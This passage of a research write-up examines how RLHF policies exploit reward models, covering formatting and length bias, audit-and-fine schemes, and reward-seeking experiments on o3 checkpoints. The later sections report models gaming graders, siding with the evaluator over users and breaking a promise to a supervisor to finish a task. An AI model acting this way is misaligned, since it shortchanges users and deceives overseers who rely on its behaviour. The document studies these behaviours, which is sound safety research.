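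The training prompts seldom contained false suggestions, so training also had few chances to make flattery more common. Flattery might well have increased with other reward models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

### Taking out one behaviour at a time

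Bold text and bullet points are easier than invented details to remove from an answer without rewriting it. Wang and colleagues wrote eight rules that each delete one kind of feature and leave every other word unchanged, which avoids the side effects of asking a language model to do the editing. They then scored the shortened answer and measured how far the score had dropped.

Formatting accounted for 35% of the rent added by training for the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model. At that share, if training had added 0.8 standard deviations of rent, deleting the formatting would remove 0.28. The share was 8% for the Llama policy with the same reward model, and never above 4% with the Llama reward model. Lists of external resources accounted for about 5% with the Llama reward model, which fits its tendency to give higher scores to signs of diligence.

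Together, the eight rules explained between 6% and 30% of the added rent. This total can be smaller than the share for formatting alone because some features have negative rent. The gold reward usually gave more credit for closing summaries than the proxies did, so deleting a summary widened the gap between the gold and proxy rewards.

Formatting's share of the rent rose late in training, from −20% at step 100 to 35% at step 600 for the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model. When the same kind of reward model picked the best of many answers from the starting model, formatting accounted for none of the rent. Lamparth and colleagues accept best-of-n sampling as a less compute-intensive test of a repaired reward model, but here it would have missed the most important surface habit.

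None of the rules changes length much, so the researchers estimated length's share of the added rent by comparing the three runs of each combination. At the same step, the runs answered the same prompt at different lengths, and longer answers tended to carry more rent. By this estimate, length accounted for 14% to 30% of the added rent. The share was largest for the Qwen policy with the Llama reward model, where answers nearly quadrupled in length.

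The gold reward rose slightly with length for Qwen policies and fell for Llama policies. Wang and colleagues guess that the Qwen policies elaborated while the Llama policies padded. The estimate is only a correlation, and it overlaps with formatting because lists add length. Even so, formatting, length and the other deletable features together explain at most about half of the rent, and removing them all would still have left the invented details.

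Formatting also becomes more common as larger models are trained. Versions of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters are publicly available from several stages of training. The share of their answers with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively, during preference training. It then stayed flat in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. This pattern suggests that preference training caused the increase, but we can't tell from it whether the formatted answers were worse.

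### Random checks during training

Many animals rely on quick indicators because checking costs time or energy. An audit accepts that cost for some answers only. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of the answers that the Qwen policy wrote while training on the Qwen reward model. An answer that escaped the audit earned its proxy reward as usual. An audited answer earned

gold reward − F × (rent above a tolerance)

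where F sets the size of the fine. The tolerance was high enough to spare 90% of the starting models' answers.

The researchers kept the product of F and the share of answers audited at 1. Suppose an answer has a gold reward of 1 and its rent is 0.5 above the tolerance. If they audit 20% of answers and set F to 5, the fine is 2.5 and the answer earns −1.5 when audited. If they audit 2% and set F to 50, the fine is 25 and the answer earns −24 when audited. The average fine per such answer, counting those not audited, is 0.5 in both cases. Under the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, both policies should deter equally well.

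To measure the outcome, two Gemma 4 models compared answers from the trained policy with answers from the starting model:

| Method | Share audited | F | Win rate | Capture index | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 | 1.72 |
| In between | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 | 1.90 |
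| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 | 1.73 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 | 1.67 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 | 2.24 |
| Length penalty | 0% | – | 60.4% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Lower score of two reward models | 0% | – | 61.4% | 0.22 | 1.78 |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the share audited, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Nearly all of the improvement came as the share audited rose from 2% to 5%.

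Rare severe audits halved the capture index but barely raised the win rate. The fine penalizes rent, and the capture index measures the growth of rent, so these audits trained the policy directly on the index. The index is therefore subject to Goodhart's law itself, and can improve without the answers getting much better.

Becker's model describes people who weigh the risk of getting caught, which a policy in training may not do. Wang and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation. When audits were rare, a single penalised answer could have an advantage as low as −28.7, compared with −7.5 when they were frequent, so a few answers dominated each update. If this is the main reason, limiting such extremes in training might make severe audits work better.

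Frequent audits also bring more of the gold reward into training. At a 5% audit rate, audits without fines raised the win rate by 1.4 points and audits with fines raised it by 4.3, so most of the gain came from the fines. Nobody ran the same comparison at 20%, where the extra gold reward should matter more.

Targeted audits checked an answer only when the policy's reward model scored it much higher than a reward model from another family did. They had the best win rate of any partial audit, but the two reward models increasingly disagreed as the policy changed, and the share of audited answers rose from the planned 5% to about 8%. Targeted and random audits produced about the same gain per thousand audits. There was also early but inconclusive evidence that a policy can adapt to a predictable audit rule.

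Two common fixes did worse than using no audits. The length penalty cut answers to 152 tokens, well under their original length, and the unbacked share of the gain rose to 60%. Some of that rise could be bias substitution, but the penalty probably removed useful content too. Taking the lower of two reward models' scores lengthened answers to 728 tokens on average, and judges liked them less. Each of these conditions had only two runs.

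### Who checks the auditor?

The gold reward and the judges' verdicts differ on that last repair. Using the lower of two scores gave answers a gold reward of 1.78, against 1.67 with no audits. The disagreement is reversed for targeted audits, which had the same gold reward as no audits but won 6.5 percentage points more of their comparisons. In each case, at least one of these two proxies for quality must be wrong.

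The Gemma judges agreed with the gold reward on about 85% of test pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so on 87% of the pairs it decided. But all of these evaluators are language models that could share preferences people don't have, and the study has no human ratings of the answers.

Fein and colleagues had found that the two models behind the gold reward favour a user's wrong suggestion 24% and 31% of the time on questions they would otherwise get right. Both also prefer a blunt wrong answer to a hedged one. Any feature that both the gold reward and the proxy overrate counts here as real quality. The proxies learned from the gold reward's choices and probably picked up some of its mistakes, so the true unbacked share may be higher than 41% to 66%.

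The gold reward was still a useful check on the most important habit, inventing details about nonexistent things. In the starting models' answers, it scored invented details 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations below honest uncertainty. However, an automated search had found that one of the gold reward's two models favours invented details in other settings.

Audits need an evaluator that is better than the reward model. This experiment included one by design, and it was practical to use on every answer. Scoring every answer with it worked better than any partial audit. Auditing makes sense when using the better evaluator on every answer is impractical, as with a specialist who spends an hour checking the facts. The specialist's mistakes then affect which answers receive penalties.

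The other big uncertainty is how the policy's size affects the results. A larger policy may have more real ability for training to bring out, which would lower the capture index, but it may also find whatever the reward model overrates more quickly. Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test this, and they ran the audits on only one of their four combinations.

### A model that follows the evaluator's wishes

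The small policies learned what each reward model rewarded by trial and error over hundreds of updates, without needing any concept of a reward model. A more capable model might have that concept, and might adjust its answers to whatever it believes the evaluator rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested for it in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at four points in a training run without safety training.

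Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour, because a model that seeks the evaluator's approval and one that follows its developers' intent act alike whenever the evaluator rewards the intended behaviour. Asking the model to choose between the two doesn't help much, since it may recognise the question as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of made-up articles, memos and transcripts describing an evaluator that rewards one style of code and users or developers who prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.

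If each of the two copies uses the quotation marks, double or single, that its evaluator is said to like, even though users want the other kind, the model is siding with the evaluator. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so the copies couldn't simply imitate one.

Later versions sided with the evaluator more than earlier ones did, on average over 14 coding tests and three features of style. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the preference changed comparatively little.

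The same method worked for honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version | Broken promises if it believes the evaluator rewards finishing | Broken promises if it believes the evaluator rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

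The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate before it read any documents. The notable change was therefore towards honesty, and it came from being told that honesty is rewarded. This result is encouraging only while the model expects that reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, gives a stranger example. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray piece of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. The late version reasons about the grader and returns 4. The researchers chose this example for effect, and it is little evidence of how often this behaviour occurs.

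### Why this would limit fixes for single features

Removing the reward for length works on a policy that has learned to write long answers, but does much less to one that has learned to find out what the evaluator rewards. Such a policy can drop the padding as soon as it stops earning reward and move to the next feature the evaluator overrates. Bias substitution would then no longer depend on which features happen to occur together in the starting model's answers.

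It would also be harder to tell whether a fix had worked. A model that behaves well because it expects a reward passes the same tests as one that would behave well anyway. Højmark and colleagues worry that training against a bad habit may change only what the model believes about the evaluator in that setting, without making it less willing to please evaluators.

It is not yet known how common reward-seeking is. The rising trend comes from one training run of one family of models, and the document training could have changed the models in ways nobody checked. The team did validate the method on models with known loyalties. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the evaluator more than the original models did. In one, the average difference on the choice between two ways of writing a loop rose from 33 to 86 points, while in the other it rose only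 from 2 to 15.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, using public versions from before and after its training on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training doesn't produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that on a new model a null result could simply mean a poor setup.

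It also isn't settled whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to correct. Højmark and colleagues put that question first in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*. They think the strongest argument that it does concerns a model that pleases its overseers now to get something else later. The o3 experiments can't distinguish such a model from one that seeks reward for its own sake.
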